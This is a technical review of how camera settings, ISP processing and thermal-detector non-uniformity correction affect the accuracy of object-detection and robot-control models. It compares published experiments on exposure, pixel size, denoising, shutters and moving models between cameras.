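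Liu, Lian and colleagues also tried to extend dynamic range by combining exposures of 2, 4 and 8 milliseconds. This gave an AP of 77.6, slightly below the 79.3 from a single exposure set by the centre of the scene. They point out that the two methods can differ in rare but important cases, and an average over ordinary streets would barely change if a model missed a car hidden in glare at the end of a tunnel.

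In the pixel-size tests, the detector's area stayed fixed while the pixels ranged from 1.5 to 6 microns across, so the image width fell from 2,546 pixels to 634. Larger pixels generally lowered the score. Models performed well when the new detector's pixels were half the size of those used in training, and badly when they were larger. One model trained with 6-micron pixels even did slightly better on 3-micron images than on 6-micron ones. On this evidence, moving to finer pixels is safer than moving to coarser ones, though the balance could shift in dim light, where large pixels are less noisy.

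### Raw images and robots

In the *RAWild* example from the first section, a model's accuracy dropped sharply when Liu and colleagues shifted the colour temperature, exposure or bit depth of its raw images. To address this, they placed a small network between the camera and the object-detection model. The network uses the distribution of brightness in each raw image to choose a tone curve for the whole picture, then adjusts the colours locally.

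The results show that underexposed images can retain nearly all the information they seem to have lost. The tests used street photos in a normal and an underexposed version. A model fine-tuned directly on the raw images reached an mAP@50 of 86.6 on the normal photos and 76.7 on the dark ones. With the added network, the scores were 90.2 and 89.1, which reduced the gap from about ten points to about one.

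Similarly, a detector that records a very wide range of brightness may be of little benefit until its tone mapping suits the model. On the 24-bit Sony images described earlier, raw input scored 30.4, a standard ISP 41.8 and the adaptive network 55.4. The network also helped when one model was trained on images from several detectors with bit depths from 10 to 24, raising mAP@50 from 25.4 to 35.3. This is a large improvement, but the model's performance still depends heavily on the camera.

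Small recognition errors can cause a robot to fail at its task. In *RawVLA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. They varied exposure, noise, colour, tone and bit depth one at a time in simulated tasks, keeping the objects and the robot the same.

Exposure had the largest effect, with the models working well only within a limited range around the normal setting and failing completely when images were very dark or very bright. They tolerated mild noise, but success fell quickly once noise became moderate. The experiment varied noise and brightness separately, whereas a real camera in dim light would produce images that are both dark and noisy. World-action models, a related family, were more fragile in most of these tests.

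Bit depth mattered least. The main group of models kept working with only three bits per colour (eight levels) but clearly declined at two. This is compatible with the 2019 results because the two studies removed bits at different points. Liu, Zhou and colleagues rounded the finished image, after tone mapping had spread the useful brightness over the whole scale. The 2019 simulation rounded at the detector, where a dark car may have only a few levels to begin with. The converter's bit depth therefore deserves more attention than that of the final picture.

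Liu, Zhou and colleagues then trained an adaptive ISP for each robot model without changing the model itself. The average success of one model, PI-0.5, on one set of tasks was as follows.

| Lighting | Fixed standard ISP (%) | Adaptive ISP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely dark | 3.6 | 38.7 |
| Dark | 59.6 | 89.2 |
| Normal | 96.8 | 96.1 |
| Bright | 76.0 | 81.5 |
| Extremely bright | 21.8 | 66.7 |

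Better processing recovered most of the loss in dark scenes but much less of it in extremely dark ones. Part of the gain came from merging six consecutive frames to reduce noise, which produces an image that draws on more light and is also closer to the model's training images. A camera on a fast-moving platform may be less able to merge frames this way.

### Which processing steps matter

The image signal processor (ISP) is the easiest part of a camera to change, often through a firmware update, and it has the most settings. *Impact of ISP Tuning on Object Detection* (Molloy, Deegan and colleagues, 2023) measured how much eight ISP steps affect 14 object-detection models. The researchers used three cameras to take 580 raw photos of cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a car park in daylight. An expert tuned a software ISP by eye for each type of camera, and the researchers then changed one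 step at a time from that default. The models were all trained on COCO and were not retrained for the study.

Averaged over the models, the steps ranked as follows, from most to least harmful:

1. contrast
2. edge enhancement (sharpening)
3. noise removal
4. gamma correction
5. hue
6. saturation (how vivid the colours are)
7. local tone mapping
8. demosaicking

The choice among four demosaicking methods had little effect on performance. Every model's performance declined gradually as settings moved away from their defaults.

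The order depends partly on how much each setting changed. Molloy and colleagues varied gamma from 0.1 to 2.0 around a default of 0.45, raised saturation to four times its normal value, and rotated hue by up to 300 degrees. No car camera should rotate hue by 180 degrees, which turns red objects cyan. Small changes are more relevant to switching cameras, and among these, changes in contrast, gamma and saturation did the most harm. An engineer comparing two cameras would do well to check those three settings before demosaicking.

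Detection accuracy fell sooner and more severely for small objects than for large ones. With the default settings, a Faster R-CNN detected small objects better than a YOLOv5 model, with an AP of 16.7 against 13.7. Under some settings for noise removal, saturation and contrast, it did no better than YOLOv5 or did worse. The best model for distant objects can therefore change with the ISP, even with the same lens and detector.

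Heavy noise removal also made average confidence a misleading measure of performance. It blurs fine detail, so the models overlooked more objects. For Faster R-CNN, the AP lost to overlooked objects rose from 24.7 to 39.7 points, yet the average confidence score of the boxes it reported went up. Molloy and colleagues suggest that the score rose because the model missed more of the difficult objects, leaving mostly easy ones. A team that monitors average confidence for signs of camera trouble could therefore see an improvement while the model overlooks distant pedestrians more often.

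Molloy and colleagues tested fixed models, so their results include the effect of mismatch between training and test images. Vijayakumar, Brophy and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Pipeline*, removed most of this mismatch by fine-tuning models for each setting. They processed night-time raw images from a driving dataset with 21 ISP configurations, added two versions with almost no processing, and fine-tuned four object-detection models on each of the 23 versions. They tested the resulting 92 models at distances up to 75 metres.

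After fine-tuning, gamma and gain (overall amplification) had negligible effects. Gamma had been fairly harmful to the fixed models in the daylight study, so most of its harm seems to come from a mismatch between training and test images. The 2019 simulation supports this: models reached similar scores across a range of gamma values when they were trained and tested on the same value, but did badly when the exponent changed by more than about 0.1 after training.

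By contrast, across the range of saturation settings, a YOLOv8 model lost 26.2 points of mAP, even though the researchers had fine-tuned it for each setting. Faster R-CNN lost only 2.2 points on the same images. Since Faster R-CNN could still find the objects, the images must have contained most of the information needed, and YOLOv8's large loss came from that model and its training. Replacing the model in such a system might help more than replacing the camera.

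Accuracy fell with distance in every configuration, as one would expect if the limiting factors were the number of pixels a distant object covers and the amount of light it supplies, neither of which processing can increase.

### Tuning for people and tuning for models

Engineers usually tune a camera's image signal processor (ISP) until the pictures look good to them. Molloy and colleagues note that this is subjective, so two experts may tune the same camera differently. Tuning by eye can also remove information that a model needs. People like smooth, clean images, but the filter that removes noise from a night sky may also erase the faint texture of a distant cyclist.

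Earlier driving experiments suggest that tuning for the model instead can improve recognition. Yahiaoui, Horgan and colleagues (2019), in *Overview and Empirical Analysis of ISP Parameter Tuning for Visual Perception*, applied filters to images and measured how many pedestrians a recognition program found. Depending on the setting, sharpening changed the number of correct detections by −3.2% to +14.4%, and contrast changed it by −10% to +10%. Molloy and colleagues describe two later projects in which a search algorithm chose a camera's settings based on object-detection scores. One raised AP by 30% over manual tuning, and the other raised mAP by 33%.

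These gains are hard to reconcile with Molloy and colleagues' finding that changing human-tuned default settings generally made models worse. The training data may explain the difference, because COCO consists of ordinary photos processed to please people, and a model trained on it learns from images with that look. The search algorithms could also adjust many settings together, while Molloy and colleagues changed one processing step and left the rest at the expert's settings. Human tuning is therefore a reasonable starting point for a model trained on everyday photos, but a weaker choice for one that will be trained on images from its own camera.

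Vijayakumar and colleagues tested object detection without the image signal processor (ISP). After fine-tuning, their single-stage models, which locate and name objects in one pass, did about as well on raw night images as on the default ISP's output. This supports skipping the ISP to save processing, but not to improve recognition. The result depends on the retraining. When Kim and colleagues moved models between phones without retraining them, performance dropped more with raw images than with processed ones.

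### Changing answers on a still scene

A camera in automatic mode keeps adjusting its exposure, gain and white balance, so a recognition model may receive different images of a motionless object from one second to the next.

The exposure rule in the 2019 simulation shows how this can happen. It set the exposure so that the brightest part of the central region reached 90% of the detector's range, with a maximum exposure time of 16 milliseconds. Suppose a parked car in shadow is recorded at level 40 on a 255-level scale. A white van four times as bright as anything there before then crosses the centre of the view. The camera has to cut its exposure to a quarter, and the parked car falls to level 10.

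The car now looks darker, which can cause mismatch. Its light also produces only a quarter as many electrons in the sensor, so its signal-to-noise ratio falls by at least half. If the model's score for the car drops from 0.55 to 0.45 and the operating threshold is 0.50, its bounding box disappears until the van has gone. The same can happen when a cloud moves or a headlight comes into view.

White balance can similarly affect colour. Molloy and colleagues varied hue in their tests to imitate a camera that misjudges the colour of the light. Of their 14 models, RT-DETR, which uses a transformer, seemed the least sensitive to changes in hue, sharpening and contrast, although it did not score highest at the default settings.

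Some flicker would remain even with every setting locked, because noise differs from frame to frame. In Cidon and colleagues' work, phone photos of a water bottle taken a second apart received different labels with no known change of settings. Recording a still scene twice, once in automatic mode and once with locked settings, would show how much of the flicker the camera's adjustments cause. Average precision on a set of separate photos doesn't measure flicker, because a model that finds an object in half of all frames can get the same score whether the box flickers or remains for minutes at a time.

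Fixing the exposure is rarely practical outdoors because the light changes too much. An alternative is to limit how abruptly the settings can change. The adaptive image signal processor (ISP) in *RawVLA* uses its previous settings when computing new ones, partly to avoid jumps between frames.

### New camera modules in cars

Carmakers face all of these differences at once when they fit a new camera module between model years, and some of them even when the design stays the same. Müller and colleagues note that cost pressure in mass production forces compromises in car lenses, that individual lenses vary within tolerances, and that heat and ageing can alter a lens. Factories test each finished camera and scrap those outside the limits. The close link between lens sharpness and mAP suggests that manufacturers could set these limits by their effect on the recognition model as well as by how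 the picture looks.

A new module may also have a different colour-filter pattern. Most colour cameras use the Bayer pattern, in which each block of four pixels has one red filter, two green and one blue. Some car cameras use RCCC, which has one red filter and three clear ones, so it lets in more light but records little colour. A model trained on raw images from one pattern might fail on those from the other, because the bright and dark pixels are arranged differently.

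In a 2019 simulation, changing the detector's color filter pattern had no clear effect on scores. A model trained on 10-bit raw images from a Bayer detector scored 79.5 on that detector and 78.9 on an RCCC detector, compared with 79.2 for a model trained for RCCC. A model trained on monochrome images scored 78.7 on raw Bayer images. These differences are within the one-point variation between training runs. By contrast, changing from 8 to 10 bits lowered the score on the monochrome detector by 16 points.

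This result covers only detecting cars, which people recognise easily in black and white. Liu, Lian and colleagues caution that recognising traffic lights may depend more on the choice of filters. A carmaker that changes the filter pattern should therefore test traffic lights, brake lamps and coloured signs separately, because a good average for vehicles could hide poor performance on all of them.

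Resolution also matters. For models trained on simulated images and tested on real driving photos, the best simulated pixel size depended on the real camera. On Cityscapes, a set of street photos 1,920 pixels wide, AP was 57.5 after training with 1.5-micron pixels and 45.0 after training with 6-micron pixels. On KITTI, whose camera has 4.65-micron pixels, the best simulated size was 4.5 microns, though the scores for all sizes were within about three points of each other.

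Real driving datasets give a rough idea of what happens when everything changes at once. Liu, Lian and colleagues trained models on 3,000 daytime city photos from either Cityscapes or BDD, a larger American collection, and tested each model on both datasets.

| Training photos | Tested on Cityscapes | Tested on BDD |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 69.6 | 42.3 |
| BDD | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The model trained on BDD was 3.5 points behind on Cityscapes photos, while the one trained on Cityscapes was 27 points behind on BDD photos. Liu, Lian and colleagues suggest that camera variety may explain the difference, since BDD's photos came from many cameras and Cityscapes used a single type. If so, a carmaker could prepare for its next camera module by training on photos from several cameras before choosing one.

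The 27 points do not measure the camera's effect, because the datasets also differ in their streets, cars and labelling rules. The type of road seems to matter less. Within BDD, a model trained on city streets scored only about two points below one trained on highways when both were tested on highway photos, and the highway-trained model trailed by about the same amount on city photos. Labelling can matter a great deal. KITTI labels only cars whose boxes are at least 25 pixels high, and a model trained on its photos scored 89.5 on KITTI but 25.4 on BDD, where small, distant cars count as well.

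## Thermal detectors whose pixels respond unequally

The pixels in an uncooled thermal camera respond so unequally to the same heat that its raw image, unlike a visible-light camera's, is often unrecognisable and shows little except the detector's own pattern. Cameras remove most of this pattern with non-uniformity correction (NUC), and a recognition model's performance can depend heavily on how well they do it.

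### Gain, offset and a warm camera

Most low-cost thermal cameras use a microbolometer, whose pixels are tiny bridges of heat-sensitive material in a vacuum. Radiation from the scene warms a bridge and lowers its electrical resistance, by about 3% per degree, as Tempelhahn, Budzier and colleagues explain in *Shutter-less calibration of uncooled infrared cameras* (2016). The pixel's output, y, follows a straight line:

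y = g × x + o

Here x is the radiation arriving from the scene, g is the pixel's gain and o is its offset, the output it would give with no radiation from the scene. *Calibration of uncooled thermal infrared cameras* (Budzier and Gerlach, 2015) reports that gain varies by up to 20% either way across a detector, and that offsets can differ by as much as the whole signal. These differences are the main source of fixed-pattern noise. Averaging 100 frames cuts random noise to a tenth but does not reduce the fixed pattern.

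Gain and offset also drift with temperature, partly because the camera itself emits radiation in the same infrared band as the scene. Behind a lens with an f-number of 1, a pixel at the centre of the detector receives four times as much radiation from the camera's interior as from the object, and the ratio is higher for pixels nearer the edge. Some cameras hold the detector at a constant temperature, but many newer ones omit the temperature stabiliser to save power.

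Oz, Sochen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating temperatures with low-cost infrared cameras using deep neural networks*, pointed a low-cost FLIR camera at a uniform surface kept at 40 °C and took one image with the air around the camera at 18.1 °C and another at 53.7 °C. The overall grey level and the pattern across the image both changed, although the surface temperature stayed the same.

### Two-point correction

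To correct a detector, the manufacturer points it at a uniform cold surface and then a uniform hot one. Call a pixel's two readings C and H, and the radiation from the two surfaces x_C and x_H. The straight-line formula gives

H − C = g × (x_H − x_C)

The offset has cancelled out. For any later reading y, the same subtraction gives y − C = g × (x − x_C). Dividing this by the first equation removes the gain as well:

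(y − C) / (H − C) = (x − x_C) / (x_H − x_C)

The right-hand side depends only on the scene, so every pixel that receives the same radiation now gives the same fraction. To turn the fraction back into a grey level, the camera places it between the average cold reading of all pixels, C_avg, and the average hot reading, H_avg:

corrected y = C_avg + (H_avg − C_avg) × (y − C) / (H − C)

Suppose a detector has two pixels and the reference surfaces are at 20 °C and 40 °C. For simplicity, let x be five times the temperature in degrees Celsius. The average readings are 300 for the cold surface and 400 for the hot one.

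| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Offset | 100 | 300 |
| Reading of the 20 °C surface | 220 | 380 |
| Reading of the 40 °C surface | 340 | 460 |
| Reading of a wall at 32 °C | 292 | 428 |
| The same wall, corrected | 360 | 360 |
| Corrected, after B's offset rises by 16 | 360 | 380 |

Before correction, the two pixels differ by 136 levels when viewing a wall of even temperature. Correction makes them equal, but as the camera warms up, pixel B's offset drifts from 300 to 316, creating a false contrast of 20 levels. Each degree corresponds to five levels, so part of the wall now looks 4 °C warmer than the rest. *Review of Thermal Imaging Technology* (Chrzanowski, 2024) gives the smallest difference a modern uncooled camera can resolve as 0.04 °C, about a hundredth of this error. If a patch of neighbouring pixels drifts in this way, the image shows a warm spot where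 there is no warm object.

The correction is specific to one detector. Oz and colleagues warn that calibration data from one camera leaves noticeable fixed-pattern noise when applied to another. In the example, pixel A's correction would turn pixel B's reading of 428 into 473 instead of 360. A platform therefore needs new correction data when its sensor is replaced with another of the same type, even if the recognition model stays the same.

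### Shutters

Chrzanowski, a Polish professor who also runs a company that makes test equipment for thermal cameras, describes the usual correction routine. The manufacturer carries out a two-point correction at the end of production and seldom repeats it. During use, a small shutter closes in front of the detector from time to time. The shutter has a nearly uniform temperature, so the camera can treat any remaining differences between pixels as errors and subtract them.

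In the drifted example, a shutter at 30 °C would give readings of 350 on pixel A and 370 on pixel B. The camera would then subtract 20 from pixel B's readings until the shutter next closes, so both pixels would again read 360 for the wall.

A shutter provides only one reference temperature, so it can't correct a change in gain. If pixel B's gain rises by 5%, calibrating against the shutter removes the error for objects at the shutter's own temperature, but an object 20 °C warmer still appears 1 °C too hot. Shutters in mass-market cameras also sit behind the lens, close to the detector, so calibrating against them doesn't directly measure the heat from a warm lens.

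Older cameras cannot image the scene for up to a second each time the shutter closes, which Chrzanowski calls unacceptable in applications such as anti-aircraft systems. Faster shutters can cut this interruption to less than 30 milliseconds. Budzier and Gerlach note that the shutter may have to close several times a minute when the camera's temperature is changing quickly.

These closings appear in recorded data as short interruptions. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) describes them in CST Anti-UAV, a public set of thermal drone videos, and reports less fixed-pattern noise after each one. A model may therefore get its cleanest images just after a closing and its worst just before the next. A trial that covers only the first few seconds after each closing would overstate the model's performance.

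Engineers can judge the leftover pattern by measuring both it and the random noise on a uniform surface, then dividing the pattern by the noise. According to Budzier and Gerlach, the pattern is clearly visible in the picture when this ratio is above 1. Repeating the measurement from switch-on until the camera has fully warmed up would show how much the images change in ordinary use.

### Correction without a shutter

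A shutterless camera must estimate the drift another way. Tempelhahn and colleagues put three temperature probes inside a camera, then heated and cooled it in a chamber. They kept it pointed at a surface of constant temperature, so any change in the output had to come from the camera itself. For each pixel, they fitted a formula that predicts the offset from the probe readings and the detector's own thermometer.

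Correction using the detector's thermometer alone left differences between pixels with a standard deviation of 27.9 grey levels. Adding the three probes and combinations of their readings reduced this to 9.2. The probes took between 39 and 105 seconds to respond to a change in the surrounding temperature, and the pixel signals began to change before any of the probe readings did. Errors are therefore likely to be greatest during sudden temperature changes, such as when a drone climbs from warm ground into cold air.

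Other shutterless methods estimate the pattern from the images themselves. Some rely on movement, because the scene shifts across the detector while the pattern stays fixed. Oz and colleagues trained a neural network to correct a single image using the camera's temperature. It estimated scene temperatures with an average error of 0.37 °C. It also worked on a different camera from the one they had used to model the pattern, which could make sensors easier to replace.

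In Chrzanowski's experience, shutterless cameras still leave more fixed-pattern noise than cameras with shutters, especially in extreme temperatures. Around small bright sources, they also tend to produce false detail that a model could mistake for a distant target.

### Stripes and slow changes in brightness

Fixed-pattern noise often appears as vertical stripes. The pixels in a column share some electronics, including a converter and a "blind" bolometer, a reference element that does not respond to the scene. *Adaptive Dual-Frequency Denoising Network-Based Strip Non-Uniformity Correction Method* (2026) explains that these parts differ slightly from column to column, which makes whole columns too bright or too dark. Neural networks can remove the stripes, but they may also blur edges or erase small, dim targets.

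Warm optics cause a much smoother error. Heat from the lens and housing adds a glow that changes gradually across the frame, for example from a bright corner to a dark centre. Researchers often describe this brightness field, B, with a short formula in the pixel's coordinates, u across and v down:

B(u, v) = a₀ + a₁u + a₂v + a₃u² + a₄uv + a₅v² + …

If the formula stops at the third power, ten coefficients describe the whole field. Subtracting B from the image removes the glow. B is too smooth to fit a drone a few pixels wide, so the subtraction should leave the drone in the image.

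### How correction affects pedestrian detection

*Optimizing the image correction pipeline for pedestrian detection in the thermal-infrared domain* (Karam, Matias and colleagues, 2024) measures how each correction step affects a recognition model. Some of the researchers work for Lynred, a French manufacturer of infrared detectors, and the team used Lynred's correction software. They trained YOLOv4-Tiny, a small object-detection model, to find pedestrians and cyclists in the VRU dataset, which contains 6,339 thermal street images from around Grenoble, 5,944 of which were available in raw form.

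AP (on a scale of 0 to 100) was 51.8 on images that Lynred had corrected with calibration data suited to the conditions at the time, and 6.0 on raw images. A raw image contains the scene, but the model could not separate it from the noise. One likely reason is that a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, while each pixel needs its own gain and offset. Correction also uses reference readings, which the raw image does not contain.

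Karam and colleagues then trained and tested the same kind of model on three more sets of corrected thermal images: a driving dataset from the camera maker FLIR and the pedestrian datasets CVC-14 and KAIST.

| Training images | AP on CVC | AP on VRU | AP on FLIR | AP on KAIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVC | 77.2 | 18.2 | 33.5 | 9.2 |
| VRU | 65.5 | 52.0 | 71.4 | 14.0 |
| FLIR | 62.7 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 5.0 |
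| KAIST | 18.4 | 7.3 | 33.0 | 44.6 |
| CVC, VRU and FLIR together | 76.1 | 41.9 | 83.3 | 16.9 |

As with phones, the losses depend on which dataset is used for training and which for testing. A model trained on VRU scored 65.5 on CVC, while one trained on CVC scored only 18.2 on VRU. The cameras are only part of the reason. VRU is harder, with crowds, tiny pedestrians, and summer heat that leaves people little warmer than the street. KAIST has poor labels, so the scoring sometimes counts a correctly detected person as a false alarm.

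Training on three combined datasets improved performance on FLIR but lowered it by 10 points on VRU. FLIR supplied about 21,000 images and the other two about 6,000 each, so the small model may have fitted mainly to FLIR. Adding images from other cameras can therefore hurt performance, at least with a model of this size.

### Calibrating for the wrong temperature

In the rest of their experiments, Karam and colleagues reprocessed the raw VRU images in different ways, trained a new model on each version, and tested it on all the datasets except KAIST. They processed the VRU test images in the same way as the training images, but kept the FLIR and CVC test images the same throughout.

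For "shutter" correction, the researchers used reference images of 10 °C and 40 °C scenes, both taken at the same ambient temperature. They varied this ambient temperature from 10 °C to 50 °C. Scores on VRU stayed within a few points between 10 °C and 35 °C. On FLIR, AP peaked with calibration at 20 °C and was more than 30 points lower at 35 °C. On CVC, AP peaked at 25 °C and then fell similarly.

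Karam and colleagues suggest that the FLIR and CVC images were taken in cooler weather than the VRU images. That may help explain where the peaks fall, but the calibration temperature altered only the training images, not the FLIR or CVC ones. A poor calibration probably left a pattern in the VRU images that the model learned during training. The VRU test images had the same pattern but the FLIR and CVC images did not, so much of the 30-point fall would come from this mismatch between training and test images.

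Shutterless correction added a third set of reference images, taken at a second ambient temperature. This nearly removed the effect of calibration temperature, leaving a significant drop only at 50 °C. With only NUC and tone mapping, shutterless correction also gave higher AP than shutter correction: 46.7 against 43.2 on VRU, 73.0 against 70.1 on FLIR and 66.2 against 61.6 on CVC.

This result is consistent with Chrzanowski's preference for shutters, because the "shutter" version relied on one factory calibration and no shutter closed during the recording to update it. Lynred's own corrected images, whose calibration matched the conditions, did better than either version, with an AP of about 52 on VRU. The experiment shows the danger of calibrating at a single temperature and never updating the result, but it does not measure how a working shutter would compare with shutterless correction.

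### Tone mapping and destriping

Simply rescaling the raw values gave poor results, with the same low contrast as in Richards's kitchen image. The images could in principle span about 16,000 levels, but the useful range was closer to 1,000 after allowing for defective pixels.

Karam and colleagues compared nine of Lynred's tone-mapping methods. One called "dynamic" was best on VRU after shutter correction but was not among the best after shutterless correction. For shutterless correction, they chose a method that sets its limits at three standard deviations either side of the image's average. The choice of method made only a modest difference on VRU and a larger one on FLIR and CVC, whose images had their own tone mapping.

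*Thermal Chameleon* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best tone mapping also depends on the task and the scene's temperature. It replaces fixed tone mapping with a network that converts the same raw 14-bit image differently for each task, and this network generalised better in both object detection and distance estimation.

Destriping helped when the earlier correction was weaker. After shutter correction, the best combinations that included destriping gained about 1 point on VRU, 3 on FLIR and nearly 4 on CVC. Destriping added 10 to 11 milliseconds per image to a process that otherwise took about 2. After shutterless correction, the gains were too small to justify the delay. Replacing defective pixels made little difference after either correction.

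Running only NUC and tone mapping, instead of every step of shutterless processing, cut the time per image from 57 to 32 milliseconds and raised AP on VRU from 42.9 to 46.7.

### Why denoising did more harm on other cameras

Most of that loss came from spatial denoising, which smooths each image by blending nearby or similar areas. It makes thermal images nicer to look at, but it lowered AP in every combination that included it. The table compares processing without spatial denoising, with it as the only extra step, and with the best combination of steps for each test set.

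| Correction of the VRU images | AP on VRU | AP on FLIR | AP on CVC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutter, no extra steps | 43.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| Shutter, spatial denoising only | 38.7 | 53.9 | 32.8 |
| Shutter, best result with denoising | 40.9 | 57.7 | 42.8 |
| Shutterless, no extra steps | 46.7 | 73.0 | 66.2 |
| Shutterless, spatial denoising only | 43.1 | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Shutterless, best result with denoising | 44.1 | 64.6 | 48.4 |

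For shutter correction, the paper's text gives best-case losses of 3 points on VRU, 13 on FLIR and more than 19 on CVC. Its table gives slightly smaller losses of 2.3, 12.4 and 18.7 points. Either way, denoising did several times more harm on FLIR and CVC than on VRU.

Karam and colleagues attribute the loss to blur, which makes small objects hard to tell from the background. This explains the VRU result well, since they had denoised those test images too, but it is a weaker explanation for FLIR and CVC, whose test images were never filtered and so kept their detail. A more likely cause of the extra loss, which Karam and colleagues do not discuss, is the mismatch between the smoothed images the model learned from and the unsmoothed ones it was tested on.

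If the drop on VRU is a fair estimate of the harm from blur, mismatch would account for about 12 of the 16 points lost on FLIR to denoising alone after shutter correction, and about 24 of the 29 lost on CVC. These figures are rough because training on blurred images may also have made the model worse at finding small pedestrians in any image. Running the same filter over the FLIR and CVC test images would help show whether mismatch is the cause. If it is, the scores should rise even though the filter removes detail.

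A team that changes thermal cameras should therefore check whether the old and new cameras apply the same denoising. The switch could reduce a recognition model's accuracy far more than a test on one camera's images would suggest.

### Training correction and detection together

Karam and colleagues chose their correction before training the model. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection-Friendly Nonuniformity Correction*, trained the correction and the detector together in a system called UniCD, which finds drones in images with an unwanted brightness pattern that varies gradually across the frame. One network estimates the ten numbers that describe this pattern and subtracts it, and a second network looks for drones in the result. Training adjusts both networks to reduce detection errors. An additional penalty makes the second network respond to the corrected image as it would to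 a clean one.

Fang and colleagues made 30,000 synthetic images by adding brightness fields to clear pictures from a public drone dataset. They collected another 20,000 real images with natural brightness fields, showing drones at distances from 50 metres to 2 kilometres. They trained on the synthetic images and tested on both kinds. The table gives recall, the share of drones found, for three versions built from the same parts. In every case, at least 99% of detections were correct.

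| Version | Recall on synthetic images (%) | Recall on real images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 69.4 | 88.7 |
| Correction and detection trained separately | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| Trained together | 82.2 | 90.1 |

On real images, separate correction gave worse results than no correction. Joint training did better, but scored only 1.4 points above the uncorrected version. The real images had fairly mild brightness fields, whereas Fang and colleagues deliberately made the synthetic ones severe, because existing models can find drones without correction when the field is weak. The 12.8-point gain on synthetic images therefore reflects difficult conditions rather than typical ones.

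On real images, correction improved the contrast between drone and background by the same factor, 1.286, whether training was joint or separate. This suggests that joint training helped mainly by fitting the detection network to corrected images. As with denoising, cleaner images did not always lead to better recognition. On synthetic images, separate training produced images closer to the clean originals than joint training did, but the model found fewer drones in them.

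*Degraded Infrared Small Object Detection via Degradation-Adapted Physics-Guided Restoration* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with planes and ships. A small model, YOLO11n, reached an mAP of 38.6 when trained directly on images with synthetic brightness fields. Adding one of three separate correction methods gave between 35.2 and 39.7. UniCD reached 57.2, and the paper's own system, which also handles fog, reached 58.0. This is not a fully independent check, because the two teams share two members and both relied heavily on synthetic fields.

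Retraining alone may not be enough. YOLO11n was trained on the degraded images and still scored about 19 points below the systems that estimated the field and removed it. Those systems started from the same images, so lost information does not explain the gap.

### Cooled detectors

Many military cameras use cooled detectors, which a refrigerator holds at a steady low temperature. Cooled detectors cost more than uncooled ones but have less random noise. Chrzanowski describes fixed-pattern noise as a particularly strong problem in uncooled cameras, but cooled detectors also need correction. *Characterizing the spatial non-uniformity and temporal stability* (2025), a study of two types of cooled detector for imaging gas leaks, treats fixed-pattern noise as inherent in the technology.

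Budzier and Gerlach note that photon-counting detectors, which include most cooled ones, often respond nonlinearly. A two-point correction is then exact only at the two reference temperatures. Cooled cameras also have less random noise, which makes any leftover pattern more visible. Chrzanowski puts the smallest temperature difference a cooled camera can resolve at about 0.02 °C, half the uncooled figure. A leftover pattern of 0.04 °C would therefore equal the random noise in an uncooled camera and be twice as strong as the noise in a cooled one.

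Published work gives little basis for predicting how much such a pattern would harm a recognition model on a military platform. In the experiments that varied the correction, Karam and colleagues trained only on images from one manufacturer's detectors. Both they and Lu and colleagues used mainly small models, which may tolerate leftover noise less well than large ones. All three teams varied the correction or the brightness field rather than the detector itself. Few public images come from cooled military cameras, so an operator fitting one would have to record its own images at several ambient temperatures and from a cold start.

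## Two thermal cameras recording the same drones

Most tests that move a model between thermal cameras also change the place, the weather and the objects in view. Bhattacharya, Nowak and colleagues (2023), in *A Dataset of Infrared Images for Deep Learning based Drone Detection*, avoided much of this variation by filming the same drone flights with two long-wave infrared cameras at once. One was a handheld FLIR that records 640 by 480 pixels. The other was an InfraTec that records 1,024 by 768 pixels through a zoom lens and is heavy enough to need a tripod.

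The team, from Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, filmed at two sites. At a small harbour, one type of drone flew in front of buildings, trees and trucks. On the university's football field, three other types flew 100 to 200 metres from the cameras.

### Moving a model from one camera to the other

Lenhard, Kels and Koch of the German Aerospace Center used these recordings in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* They trained three object-detection models on the harbour images, one on the FLIR's, one on the InfraTec's and one on both. All three were YOLOv8l models, with about 44 million parameters, trained from scratch. The researchers chose a large model so that limited capacity would be less likely to hide the effect of the data. They then tested each model on the campus images from both cameras. Even when the camera was the same as in training, the site and the drones were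 new.

The table gives mAP@25, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 25% overlap rule is lenient, which suits very small objects.

| Training images | Number of training images | Tested on FLIR (14,251 images) | Tested on InfraTec (2,446 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIR | 26,368 | 0.625 | 0.459 |
| InfraTec | 23,373 | 0.614 | 0.690 |
| Both | 49,741 | 0.692 | 0.619 |

If an operator replaces a FLIR camera with the InfraTec, the old model's score falls from 0.625 to 0.459, while a retrained model reaches 0.690. By the three-measurement comparison from the first section, the mismatch is 0.231, and the new sensor appears to add 0.065. An operator who kept the old model would probably conclude that the InfraTec was the worse camera.

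In the other direction, the old model falls from 0.690 to 0.614 on FLIR images. Retraining on FLIR images would raise it only to 0.625, so the camera mismatch accounts for just 0.011 of the drop.

Lenhard and colleagues also scored the models under stricter overlap rules, which makes it possible to check how firm these differences are.

| Required overlap | Mismatch, FLIR to InfraTec | Mismatch, InfraTec to FLIR | InfraTec's apparent gain over FLIR |
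|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.231 | 0.011 | +0.065 |
| 50% | 0.306 | 0.012 | +0.065 |
| Average over 50% to 95% | 0.144 | 0.042 | −0.060 |

The mismatch is larger when moving to the InfraTec than when moving from it, under every scoring rule. The InfraTec's advantage is much less certain, because it becomes a disadvantage when the boxes have to fit tightly. The InfraTec might therefore be the better choice for a platform that only needs to raise an alarm, but perhaps not for one that needs a drone's exact position.

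### What else differed between the recordings

The InfraTec's extra pixels hardly reached the model, so they are unlikely to explain any gain. YOLOv8l took images 640 pixels wide, so the software shrank each InfraTec frame to the FLIR's size. The typical campus drone also filled less of the InfraTec's frame, 0.073% against 0.106%, so at the model's input it was about 15 pixels across from the InfraTec and 18 from the FLIR. Before fitting a higher-resolution sensor, it helps to check whether the software will shrink its images to fit the model's input.

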